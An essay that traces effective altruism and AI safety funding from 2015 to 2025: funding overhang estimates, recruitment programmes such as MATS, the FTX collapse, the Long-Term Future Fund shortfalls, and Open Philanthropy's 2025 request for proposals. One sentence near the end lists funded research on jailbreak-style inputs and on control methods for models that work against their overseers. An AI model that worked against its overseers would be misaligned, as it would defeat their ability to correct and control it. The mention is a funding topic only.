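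Todd arrived at the first figure by listing donors and guessing how much of each fortune would go to these causes. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion and the FTX founders for $16.5 billion. The next largest item, at $3.3 billion, was the present value of future giving by GiveWell's other donors. Todd thought the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. He put the 2015 figure at about $10 billion and the growth since then at 37 per cent a year over five years. Over the six years to mid-2021, the growth rate was nearer 29 per cent.

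Rethink Priorities, a research group, had used the 2019 survey of the movement to estimate that it had 6,500 active members (90 per cent range 4,700 to 10,000). Todd applied the same method to the 2020 survey and estimated that membership had grown by about 14 per cent, to about 7,400, though he saw a reasonable chance that it had not grown at all. About 2,600 of the 7,400 were highly committed.

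Grants had grown much more slowly than donors' wealth. The movement was spending about $420 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of that wealth. Todd thought this spending had risen by 21 per cent a year since 2015, about as fast as the number of people in the movement, which had also grown more slowly than donors' wealth.

Todd illustrated the surplus with round numbers, assuming that donors employ 30 per cent of the movement's members at $100,000 each and can spend 2 per cent of their capital every year without running it down. In 2015, $10 billion would have yielded $200 million a year, and employing 750 people would have cost $75 million, leaving $125 million unused. In 2021, $50 billion would have yielded $1 billion, and employing 2,250 people would have cost $225 million, leaving $775 million unused.

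On these assumptions, there would still be a surplus of $445 million a year without FTX's $16.5 billion. The surplus depends much more on the number and cost of jobs. If donors employed half the members at $250,000 each, including overheads, they would spend almost all of the $1 billion. The calculation is of limited use for AI safety because Todd did not count that field's money or people separately. He had the impression that money had grown faster for longtermist causes (those chosen for their effect on the far future, including AI risk) than for global health.

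### The "funding overhang"

Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang", and the phrase spread. In October 2021 he told a conference in London that the movement should be more ambitious, according to the summary of *The growth of effective altruism* (Todd, 2021). By the following summer he wanted people to drop the phrase, because it implied a correct amount of money, beyond which more was useless (Todd, 2022, *Let's stop saying funding overhang*). He preferred to talk about the funding bar. He roughly guessed that the bar for longtermist grants was 10 units of value per dollar in 2015, 2 at its recent low, and 3 after the market fall of 2022.

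A reader named Vaidehi replied that 80,000 Hours often published a simple, catchy idea and later warned people that they had taken it too far. Todd partly agreed. He thought the early promotion of earning to give had done the most damage, and doubted that anyone had chosen the wrong career because of "funding overhang".

*What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022) defended the phrase. It described a flow of people who want to do projects and a flow of money available to pay for them. In an overhang, most of the money goes unspent that year, and one more good person can get funding without displacing anyone. A commenter pointed out that this holds only for people who meet funders' standard for support, so a programme that produces people just below that standard does not reduce the overhang. The author agreed, but thought that the standard depended heavily on what people knew about the field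 and on whether they found the right role.

### What the money bought

Claire Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy paid for much of the recruitment. It committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and had committed more than $65 million for 2022 by 10 March that year. Karnofsky and Berger report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million of grants across all its causes in 2021, so recruitment for longtermist work accounted for up to 15 per cent of that total.

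In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel (2022) wrote that, in her experience, most longtermist projects lacked suitable people who shared their aims. Money was plentiful (she cited Todd for its growth), but there were too few grantmakers to direct it, and her team had more promising ideas than it could carry out. *Open Phil's longtermist EA movement building team is hiring* put the number of people significantly engaged with effective altruism at 2,000 to 3,000 and argued that it should be far larger.

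Plentiful money also changed how Zabel's team chose its grants. She expected most proposals of the kind it already funded to clear the lower bar, so the team spent less time evaluating them and more time creating new programmes. It began to care more about results per hour of staff time than results per dollar. Scholarships suited this approach because they turned money into training with little work by experienced people. Zabel also had some evidence that the earlier grants had worked, because enough people whose work her advisers thought promising had said the funded projects significantly helped them get into it.

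The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, mainly to test ways of giving money away quickly. It gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Fund staff checked the regrantors' proposed grants mainly for possible harm and usually approved them within 72 hours. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June.

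These are some of the recruitment and training programmes that the two funders supported in 2022:

| Programme | What it offered | Funder and date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, third cohort | Supervised AI safety research | Open Philanthropy, November | $3.6 million |
| ML Safety Scholars | Nine-week summer course for up to 100 students | Future Fund, by June | up to $490,000 |
| BlueDot Impact | Introductory courses, including one on AI safety | Open Philanthropy, June | $2.0 million |
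| University Organizer Fellowship | Support for people running student groups | Open Philanthropy, September | $3.1 million |
| Harvard Square coworking space | An office near the university | Open Philanthropy, August | $8.9 million |
| Atlas Fellowship | Scholarships and a summer programme for high-school students | Open Philanthropy, March; Future Fund, by June | $5 million each |

Only MATS and ML Safety Scholars were specifically about AI safety. MATS (Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars) began as a two-month programme in which students worked under a mentor on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first cohort in November 2021. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records $1,008,127 for the second cohort in April 2022, a sum Open Philanthropy revised in January 2023. Open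 Philanthropy gave another $457,380 for an office and operations in London, according to its *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022).

The third cohort received $2,047,268 through one charity (Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*, 2022) and $1,538,000 from Open Philanthropy through another. Support per cohort had risen about eighteenfold in a year. The stated purpose hardly changed. The grants were meant to give talented people talks, workshops and mentoring, and to connect them with alignment researchers. This was sensible, but the grant descriptions did not specify which jobs participants were expected to fill.

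The reasons for the other programmes were more general. Zabel hoped to fund more projects that steered suitable people into AI safety research specifically, and cited the introductory course that BlueDot Impact grew out of. Open Philanthropy hoped that its Century Fellowship, which received $1.0 million for its 2022 cohort, would make building the movement a more viable career. The Harvard office fits Zabel's willingness to spend money to save people's time. The Future Fund described its Atlas grant as support for promising teenagers' education, and Zabel expected her own team to work more with high-school students.

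The Future Fund also made more than 30 grants of between $1,450 and $175,000 to help individuals develop skills or change career. More than 20 others, of $3,000 to $20,000, supported university students' summer research, mostly on AI safety. The fund thought regrantors would know of promising people its staff had never heard of. Beckstead and colleagues gave one unusually clear example of a grant changing what someone did, though in biosecurity. A regrantor read a paper by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended a grant. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm.

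### What share went to capacity building?

Open Philanthropy's published grants dated 2022 include about $72 million for AI risk and about the same amount for longtermist community building. Roughly $10 million of the AI money, or about 14 per cent, went to capacity building, such as courses, fellowships, career changes and a student office. That share excludes the community-building grants.

That figure is too low, because many people who came through the general programmes went on to work on AI. Counting the whole community-building budget would raise the share to 57 per cent, which is too high because the budget also supported biosecurity, philosophy and general teaching about effective altruism. Counting half of it gives about 43 per cent. A reasonable estimate for 2022 is between a quarter and a half, and most of the uncertainty is about how to divide the general spending.

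The Future Fund's figures are harder to use. By June 2022 it had put $20 million into AI and $34 million into effective altruism, but it did not separate research from training within its AI grants, and some of the effective altruism money had nothing to do with AI.

Open Philanthropy's labels are not reliable enough for a finer estimate. For the next MATS cohort, Open Philanthropy put a $428,942 grant under AI risk, while Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* lists a companion grant to another charity under community building. Open Philanthropy's *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects* (2022) now appears under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a broader name for the same area.

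Grant dates also distort the yearly totals, because a grant that covers several years counts entirely in the year Open Philanthropy made it. Zabel had committed more than $65 million by early March, but the published community-building grants dated January to March come to about $16 million. Some of the difference may be in grants dated later in the year or listed under other names.

Some funders also passed money to each other. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $7.8 million from its community-building budget to Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the LTFF, to distribute as smaller grants. Adding up both funders' grants may therefore count some money twice, and some of the money may have paid for research. Asya Bergal, a member of Zabel's team who also wrote reports for the LTFF, said that the fund's giving had increased significantly in 2021, that the fund had received two large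 grants from institutions, and that some of its grantees had asked it not to publish their details.

### The argument over free spending

Many people in the movement found the new money unsettling. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022) was written by someone who had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal to consider applying for a salary five times as large. In April, Rosenfeld (2022) argued in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* that although most of the spending was probably worthwhile, it was worrying in two ways.

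One risk was to the movement's reputation. Student groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners and free retreats. Rosenfeld now heard more objections to the spending than to the movement's ideas, including from committed members and from a sympathetic student who might otherwise have become more involved. The spending could drive away the people who cared most about using money well, who were among those the movement wanted to recruit.

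Rosenfeld also worried that the money would distort people's judgement. A first-year student who read a free book about effective altruism could soon be paid to run a longtermist group and fly to conferences around the world. He asked how hard such a student would look for flaws in longtermism. He had spoken to several organisers who were not convinced by it but followed the money anyway, and had heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to believe in effective altruism for a free trip. These are anecdotes, and nobody knew how common such cases were. But such incentives were especially risky in longtermism, because its philosophy is difficult and people see few results that could show them they were wrong.

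Other critics were more concerned about people who did not share the movement's aims at all. They argued that opportunists would tend to rise because they would spend their time gaining influence while honest staff did the work. Once in charge, the opportunists could distort the information that funders relied on. Sceptics replied that most applicants were still refused, and that anyone who wanted a second grant would have to show results.

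Some replies to Rosenfeld questioned whether spending put good people off. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said that when he first joined, the movement's reluctance to pay for obviously useful things had made him doubt that it took its ideals seriously. Ben West, who had hiring experience, had met more candidates who asked why an important job did not pay well above market rates than candidates who thought the pay suspiciously high. Todd thought that frugality had signalled sincerity because it was hard to fake, but that it also excluded people with families or little money. He wanted new signals, such as giving away a tenth of one's income or focusing hard on the most important problem.

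William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded 80,000 Hours and was on the Future Fund's team, gave the fullest reply in May. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) accepted most of the worries. He feared that a reputation for extravagance could threaten the movement's survival and that people would start to believe whatever won them grants. His remedies included a wider range of funders, more criticism of accepted views, and a readiness to close weak projects. He also said that money was still hard to get, since the Future Fund had rejected over 95 per cent of applications to its open call.

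But MacAskill thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. People criticise an organisation that wastes money, he argued, but not a person who never founds one. He called for "judicious ambition", and defended cheap experiments with an invented example in which a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 and 99 achieve nothing. The other reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20 per cent more good per dollar than the funder's next best option. The extra good is worth $20 million, twice the cost of all the grants.

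This is a good argument for trying many things, provided that the funder can tell which one worked. Zabel's team was cutting back on evaluation at the same time. That was sensible for small grants that would clearly pass the bar, because it saved time, but MacAskill's method depends on careful evaluation afterwards. His reply also doesn't fully answer Rosenfeld's concern about judgement, because a student who believes what funders want to hear can look like a success for years.

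### From a stock of money to a case for recruitment

MacAskill argued directly for recruitment. The movement had spent roughly $200 million on building itself up and had gained more than $30 billion in committed wealth, a return of about 150 to 1. He thought the return should be well above 10 to 1 even for someone who doubted that the movement could find another FTX. A $200 place on a student retreat would pay for itself if it had more than a one in 500,000 chance of producing someone who gave $100 million.

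But this measures success in money, which the movement supposedly had in abundance. If people were the scarce resource, the relevant return was the number of additional suitable workers, and the $30 billion is almost no evidence of that. The measure is also an average dominated by a few donors. A funder deciding whether to double its spending needs to know what the next dollar will achieve, which may be far less than the average.

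A large stock of money justifies a lower funding bar for every kind of spending, not just recruitment and training. Funders could have used it to pay for more research, hire specialists from outside the movement, raise salaries, or save for later. MacAskill himself listed computing power for the most safety-conscious AI laboratories among the things that could use up all the available money. Zabel had come to think that good research could recruit people as effectively as recruitment programmes, because it created jobs and showed newcomers that progress was possible. To favour recruitment, a funder needed evidence on the other premises in the four-premise case for training, especially on whether the programmes produced the kind of people the field lacked.

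Todd wrote in 2021 that the movement most needed researchers who could think of large projects, founders and managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. He would usually have preferred one additional suitable person in such a role to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million.

Supporting jobs, by contrast, were in short supply. Todd counted about 40 advertised over two months, or perhaps 240 a year, while around 1,000 early-career members were looking for one, which is about four people for each opening. He still valued those jobs highly, but their number depended on how many leaders there were. In March 2022 Zabel reported that jobs had become much easier to get and that employers competed for the best candidates, though there were still many more applicants than jobs.

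The Future Fund had a similar experience with founders. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications and took a lot of staff time, but Beckstead and colleagues found that it persuaded fewer people than they had hoped to start new projects in the fund's main areas. Publicity and ready money had not attracted many people who could create jobs for others.

Programmes for students might still have been the best way to find future leaders, if enough participants went on to lead and did so soon enough. The $10 million for the Atlas Fellowship shows how much depends on timing. Suppose the fellowship produced one additional leader, who started twelve years after the grant and worked for twenty years, with each year worth Todd's figure of $3 million. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that work would be worth about $9 million at the time of the grant, nearly enough to cover the cost. At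 the 41 per cent rate implied by the 2018 survey of leaders, the fellowship would need to produce about sixty such leaders to cover its cost. The survey figure was unreliable, but anyone who expected dangerous AI within a decade had reason to use a high rate. MATS trained people to do research within months, so its value depended much less on the distant future.

Zabel's argument about staff time was a better reason for these programmes than the amount of money available. If experienced people were scarcer than money, it made sense to fund scholarships that needed few of them. But the trainees would later need mentors and managers, so the scholarships only postponed part of the demand for experienced people. Zabel said she would become much more pessimistic about the value of her team's work if the movement showed no early sign of faster growth in the next year or two.

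The money also had to last until the trainees were ready to work. In 2021 Todd warned that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80 per cent in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it. MacAskill wrote in May 2022 that total funding could still shrink a lot over the next five years, "especially if FTX crashes".

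## November 2022 to 2023: the money contracts and the claim reverses

In early November 2022, FTX could not pay all the customers who tried to withdraw their money. According to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), the Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

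The collapse removed far more expected money than the fund had paid out. In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Skoglund and Jona (2023) put the loss at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year relative to expectations a year earlier. Some of the $132 million in grants and investments that the fund had reported by mid-2022 probably never reached recipients. Some recipients who had been paid left the money unspent in case the bankruptcy court demanded it back. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited both groups to apply for help if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. Its support for individuals' career transitions came to only $753,162, though it counted help for organisations separately.

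### A higher bar without a smaller budget

Open Philanthropy also paused most of its own new longtermist commitments that November. Karnofsky said its funding bar would have to rise because FTX's grantees now needed another funder, a fall in Meta's share price had reduced Open Philanthropy's capital, and the community it funded kept growing. The pause lasted until about the end of December, and small or urgent grants could still go ahead if they seemed very likely to pass the new bar.

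Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how Open Philanthropy chose that bar. Staff ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, and some by FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with the annual spending that would use up the money available for longtermist work in 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5 per cent, they could spend about 8 per cent of the initial capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5 per cent for 50 years.

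They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers and some grants in the fifth, such as those that took little time to investigate. By value, 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist grants were in the top four tiers and 70 per cent in the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 per cent would still have qualified.

Yet he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. More good projects were now competing for Open Philanthropy's money, so a project of a given quality was less likely to be funded. Money was also scarce partly by choice, since spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year rate. One reader urged Open Philanthropy to spend much more for a year or so. Another replied that many of FTX's projects might never find a new funder, so short exit grants might be better than continuing to fund them.

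The ranking also reflected a lower opinion of recruitment. In comments collected in *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*, Karnofsky wrote that community building now looked less valuable, if only because one of its biggest apparent successes had turned out to be harmful. MacAskill had counted FTX's fortune as a gain when he estimated the return on such spending.

### The appeals of 2023

The LTFF and its sister fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which funded movement-building, depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40 per cent of the LTFF's money and 84 per cent of the Infrastructure Fund's, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Linch is Linchuan Zhang, one of the LTFF's managers, and calebp is Caleb Parikh, who ran the funds' parent organisation, EA Funds. The LTFF spent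 about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023 and had only $992,870 in reserve on 3 July, according to EA Funds' grant report, *April 2023* (2023).

Open Philanthropy then stopped giving the two funds fixed grants. Instead, for six months, it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. In *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp wrote that the purpose was to make the funds more independent. Both funds' chairs worked at Open Philanthropy under Zabel, who sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. Both would now step down as chairs. Zabel warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement. She added that Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the money on other longtermist grants, so the match mostly let outside donors decide where that money went.

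The LTFF wanted to spend $1 million a month but expected only $360,000, including the match, which left a gap of $640,000. The Infrastructure Fund wanted to spend $800,000 a month and expected $200,000, a gap of $600,000. On 29 August Zhang and Parikh asked donors for about $2.7 million for the LTFF and $1.7 million for the Infrastructure Fund over six months. By 13 September, gifts and firm promises had reached about $1.1 million for the LTFF and $500,000 for the Infrastructure Fund. With the match, that reduced the monthly gaps to about $450,000 and $550,000. Zhang thought neither fund was still very short of money for the next six months, though both could make good use of more.

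By 21 December the LTFF had raised enough to claim its whole match. The Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and Zhang did not expect it to claim the rest by the end of January. Donors may have lost enthusiasm for building the movement, but they may also have doubted that particular fund. When the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) later interviewed funders and surveyed the community, both groups generally thought the Infrastructure Fund had not been running smoothly.

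A fund's funding gap is the cost of every project its managers think worth funding, minus the money they expect, so the fund can close any gap by raising its bar. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from -5 to +5. It required an average score of 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. According to EA Funds, the bar it adopted after FTX's collapse would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants it made earlier in 2022.

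### What another dollar would have bought

Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published that August, gave donors a much better idea of what they would be paying for. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs from the top, to see which ones each budget would reach. Zhang then blended real applications from each group into fictional ones. These are some of the results:

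| Budget for six months | Examples of grants the fund could add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist with a doctorate to study new ways that AI models fail |
| $1 million | $120,000 for a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate to develop a new way of interpreting what happens inside AI models |
| $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
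| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research topic, after an earlier training grant had produced little |
| $10 million | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security, with a focus on AI |

At the time, the fund could count on only about $1 million and wanted $5 million, so the grants at stake were mostly like the one for the master's graduate. They look like reasonable bets on capable people, but a donor could think them useful without thinking their loss would be a disaster. The $7.5 million budget corresponded to the old bar of 2.0, but before November 2022 the LTFF had never spent that much in six months, because it had received too few applications above that bar. By 2023 it was receiving more and better applications, so its shortage of money came from a larger supply of fundable people as well as a fall in donations.

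Zhang also described the typical borderline applicant, a final-year student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research. The applicant has joined a local effective altruism group or a reading group, and is clearly above average but not exceptional. A prominent researcher may be mentoring the applicant and be excited about the project, while the fund's managers are not. Zhang thought most such applicants would have been just above the fund's bar before November 2022 and a little below it afterwards. The recruitment programmes of 2021 and 2022 had tried hard to attract these students.

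Other fund managers were more worried about what they were turning down. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million. Lawrence Chan had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the Long-Term Future Fund could afford. In November the fund published another set of fictional grants, this time based on the most promising applications it had refused for lack of money.

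The people who wrote these appeals for donations had an interest in making the need look urgent. One potential donor, Tyler Maule, questioned that urgency. Parikh had guessed that $100 now was worth as much to the funds as $140 in three months. Maule pointed out that many grants were stipends for six to twelve months, so the LTFF could pay half now and the rest when large donors arrived. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, saw many problems with delayed payments and added that the fund wanted to make more grants, not larger ones. Maule's plan could have carried the LTFF through a few bad months, but Zhang did not know whether the shortage would last longer than that.

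### Trained people, smaller grants

In July 2023, Wentworth (2023) wrote in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked people and projects to fund, and usually had money left over. He thought this had reversed within the past month or two. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, but he also noted that a new funder, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more promising applications than it could pay for.

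Skoglund and Jona reported that Lightspeed received about 600 applications. The applicants asked for around $150 million in total, while the fund had originally planned to give away $5 million. The Nonlinear Network, another new funder, received about 500 applications. These figures show strong demand for money, but nobody published how many of the rejected projects were good.

Earlier recruitment had made the funding shortage worse. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that FTX's money, and the expectation of more, had encouraged new projects and probably drawn people into the field. After FTX failed, these newcomers applied to the next grant rounds alongside projects trying to replace lost funding. There is direct evidence of this at the LTFF, where Habryka attributed part of the shortage to the many MATS participants who wanted money to continue research they had begun in the program.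 Their applications were urgent and unusually good.

A training programme can succeed and still make a shortage of money worse. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the LTFF's average grant was $34,600. If 60 people finished a programme and each asked for that amount, they would need about $2.1 million in total, nearly four months of spending at the rate the LTFF could afford in September 2023. Their training would already be funded, but nobody would have set aside money for the work it was meant to lead to.

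### More organisations, or more grantmakers?

That September, Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the field needed many more employers. Apollo's first hiring round had attracted far more suitable candidates than it could take, enough, he thought, to staff a handful of new organisations. He also knew of people OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had rejected who he thought clearly should have been hired somewhere. Some MATS graduates could not find full-time work either. Most of the well-known rejections in 2019 had been for generalist jobs, but these people wanted to do technical research, the area Todd had said was short of people.

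Hobbhahn guessed that there were twice as many suitable people as places if he counted only those who could make a real contribution within a month, and up to twenty times as many if he included those who could do so within six months with decent mentoring. He thought independent research was an inadequate alternative because it was insecure, especially for people with families or established careers, and because the LTFF could no longer fund much of it. He also estimated that only 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, while the Manhattan Project had employed about 130,000. If the field had to grow tenfold every two years or so, the existing organisations could not do it alone.

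The usual objection was that a new organisation needs a good research plan and people able to lead it. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead by trying, and that a young team could begin by repeating or extending other people's work. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year. He thought little would be lost even if more than half the organisations failed, since most of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing.

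Hobbhahn admitted that he was biased, having just founded such an organisation, and that his estimate had no solid method behind it. Its upper end also assumes plenty of mentoring, which was in short supply. Failure would cost more than he suggested, since the largest of his starter grants was $1.5 million, enough for 43 average LTFF grants. His argument is stronger for people whom no funder would otherwise support than for a funder already turning away good applicants.

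Open Philanthropy could have paid for many such groups. That September, Ajeya Cotra, who led its grantmaking for technical AI safety, responded to talk that money was very tight by saying that AI safety was a top priority and that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on it but lacked the staff. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months on applicants who had lost FTX money. Nearly a year later she was still the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants. By about 2021 a team of three had been doing this work, but all of them left that year, including Nick Beckstead, who went on to run the Future Fund. Cotra had put off inviting open applications because she could not have kept up with them.

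She was also unsure how to handle new research organisations. In Open Philanthropy's experience they often brought complications, especially when the founders were young. Nobody senior had found time to settle on a policy, so every proposal needed more thought than a routine grant. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to retrain or take a doctorate. That caution is understandable, but it made it easier to train another person for the field than to create a job for them.

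In October, Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought it could easily double that amount with more staff. Skoglund and Jona noted that Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk teams were advertising 16 jobs, which suggests that the staff shortage was more than an excuse for refusing applicants.

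### Why the money did not reach the small grants

One reply to Wentworth cited Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar as a sign that it was short of money, but a funder can be short of money and staff at the same time. The bar limited what Open Philanthropy would pay for a given amount of good, and it also had too few staff to judge more proposals. Its rule for the fifth tier reflected both limits, because those grants were acceptable only if they did not take too long to investigate.

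Such a rule disadvantages small grants most. Another commenter on Wentworth's post calculated that Open Philanthropy had made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF had made 135, averaging $38,000. At that average, the LTFF has to make about 26 grants to give away $1 million. If assessing an unknown researcher takes nearly as long as assessing an established organisation, a funder with few staff will concentrate on large grants. The LTFF's part-time managers were willing to assess small grants but did not have the money to fund them.

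Passing applications between the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Open Philanthropy did not work well. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10 per cent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. The best of the rest were probably doing technical safety research, for which Open Philanthropy had no open application process. An LTFF manager expected that if they all applied, most would wait months or be told that nobody had time. Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to assessing good applications that the LTFF could not afford to fund, even though the LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy.

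The simplest solution was for Open Philanthropy to give the LTFF a large grant without waiting for other donors. It may have decided against this because it wanted the funds to be independent. Michael St. Jules, a commenter on the August appeal, suggested that the LTFF might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's higher bar, and that the match could be a kind of farewell gift. Parikh thought the offer to match donations was evidence that the LTFF still met the bar. If St. Jules was right, many of the LTFF's unfunded projects would not have received Open Philanthropy's money even if Cotra had had a full team. Otherwise, good work was going unfunded because the money and the assessors were in different organisations.

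More money would not have solved all of the LTFF's problems. Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds, and a typical decision took about a month, with an average of two months. The shortage of money made the delays worse. Managers held applications that met the old bar but not the new one, hoping donations would arrive, and spent time looking for other funders. Habryka cited these delays as a reason to support only a modest increase in the LTFF's budget.

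### Changed minds and smaller recruitment budgets

Wentworth changed his view most clearly, while a commenter from the research organisation FAR shifted less. The commenter said FAR would still usually rather hire someone above its standard than have them earn money to donate, but this preference was weakening. Donating might now be better for people with high earning potential and limited aptitude for safety research. By the definition 80,000 Hours had used in 2018, FAR was still short of people, but only of those well suited to the work.

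Hobbhahn thought AI safety was short of both money and organisations, so more money would help only if someone built places for people to work. Cotra did not accept that money was the main limit on technical grants. Outside these discussions, news of the shortage spread slowly. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* reports that its author spent about six months deciding between alignment research and earning to give, and that none of the people consulted had said the field was short of money.

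Other funders were giving more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million across all its causes in 2022 and expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's annual giving to all causes nearly doubled over two years to more than $750 million, according to its review of 2023. The lost funding was mainly FTX's, though donations to the small funds that many newcomers relied on also fell.

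Recruitment spending fell in 2023, but not to its 2021 level. CEARCH added up grants for what effective altruists call "meta" work, which includes training, community building, research on priorities and fundraising for charities. The total rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell by 39 per cent to $117 million in 2023. CEARCH left out FTX's grants because recipients might have to return them, so the fall from what people had expected was steeper than these totals show. Open Philanthropy's spending on capacity building for catastrophic risks tripled in 2022 and fell by a third in 2023, which left it at twice the 2021 level.

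The tripling is hard to reconcile with Zabel's figure for 2021 and the published grants for 2022, so some of the apparent rise and fall may reflect when Open Philanthropy recorded its grants. CEARCH's totals also cover animal welfare, global health and other causes, so they cannot show how far recruitment for AI safety fell. But $106 million of the $121 million that CEARCH classed as spending on talent over the three years was for longtermist causes.

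## From 2024: funding recovers for some kinds of work and not others

In 2023, Open Philanthropy had too few staff to invite open applications for technical safety research. It then hired more people, and in early 2025 it published a *Request for Proposals* (2025) that offered roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if enough good applications arrived. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. Applicants first submitted a 300-word summary, and staff expected to respond within two weeks.

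The request listed 21 research areas, mostly involving experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Open Philanthropy was most eager to fund eight of them, including finding inputs that make a model misbehave despite its training and testing "control" methods, which aim to prevent harm even if a model works against its overseers. It set a high bar for three others: more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list favoured areas its assessors already knew.

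The request was also "partly an experiment" to find out how much demand there was for money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the request with helping to more than triple technical safety giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when the money was spread over more than 200 grants. According to Good Ventures, one grant made through the request gave Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, $1.1 million for projects with outside researchers.

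If suitable people had been the only thing missing, a larger offer would have drawn few proposals worth funding. The result suggests that many able researchers had been waiting for money that Open Philanthropy already had but lacked the staff to give away. But the larger offer may not have been the only cause, because better AI models had made safety experiments more useful and progress in AI had brought in more qualified researchers. A few large grants may also account for much of the increase. According to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* (2026), an essay on where to donate, Redwood received a separate grant of $36.6 million in 2025. If that grant counts as technical research, it was nearly a quarter of the year's total. Coefficient Giving thought technical work was by then short of both money and people.

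### Dependence on Good Ventures

Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025), estimated that one donor, Good Ventures, still supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and often 80 per cent of the income of groups it supported. Todd had just helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he had seen what happened to groups that Good Ventures would not fund. He first posted the article in December 2024, and 80,000 Hours republished it in January 2025.

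Earlier in 2024 Good Ventures had decided to leave a handful of areas, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and to stop expanding into new causes by default. Todd listed the AI-related work it had recently stopped funding:

- many think tanks that lean Republican, the Foundation for American Innovation among them;
- problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded, such as whether AI systems can be sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth;
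- the rationality community, which grew up around the LessWrong forum and includes MIRI and Lightcone, the forum's operator;
- outreach to high-school students, which Open Philanthropy had supported through the Atlas Fellowship only two years before.

Other work was short of money for different reasons. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under American influence. Foundations can't give to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy judged that most research on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell below its funding bar.

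Moskovitz said he was limited by the attention each cause took and the criticism it exposed him to, not by money. He preferred to leave causes he was unsure about to donors who believed in them. This is reasonable for a donor, but a group that had relied on him could lose most of its income even though neither the quality of its work nor his wealth had changed.

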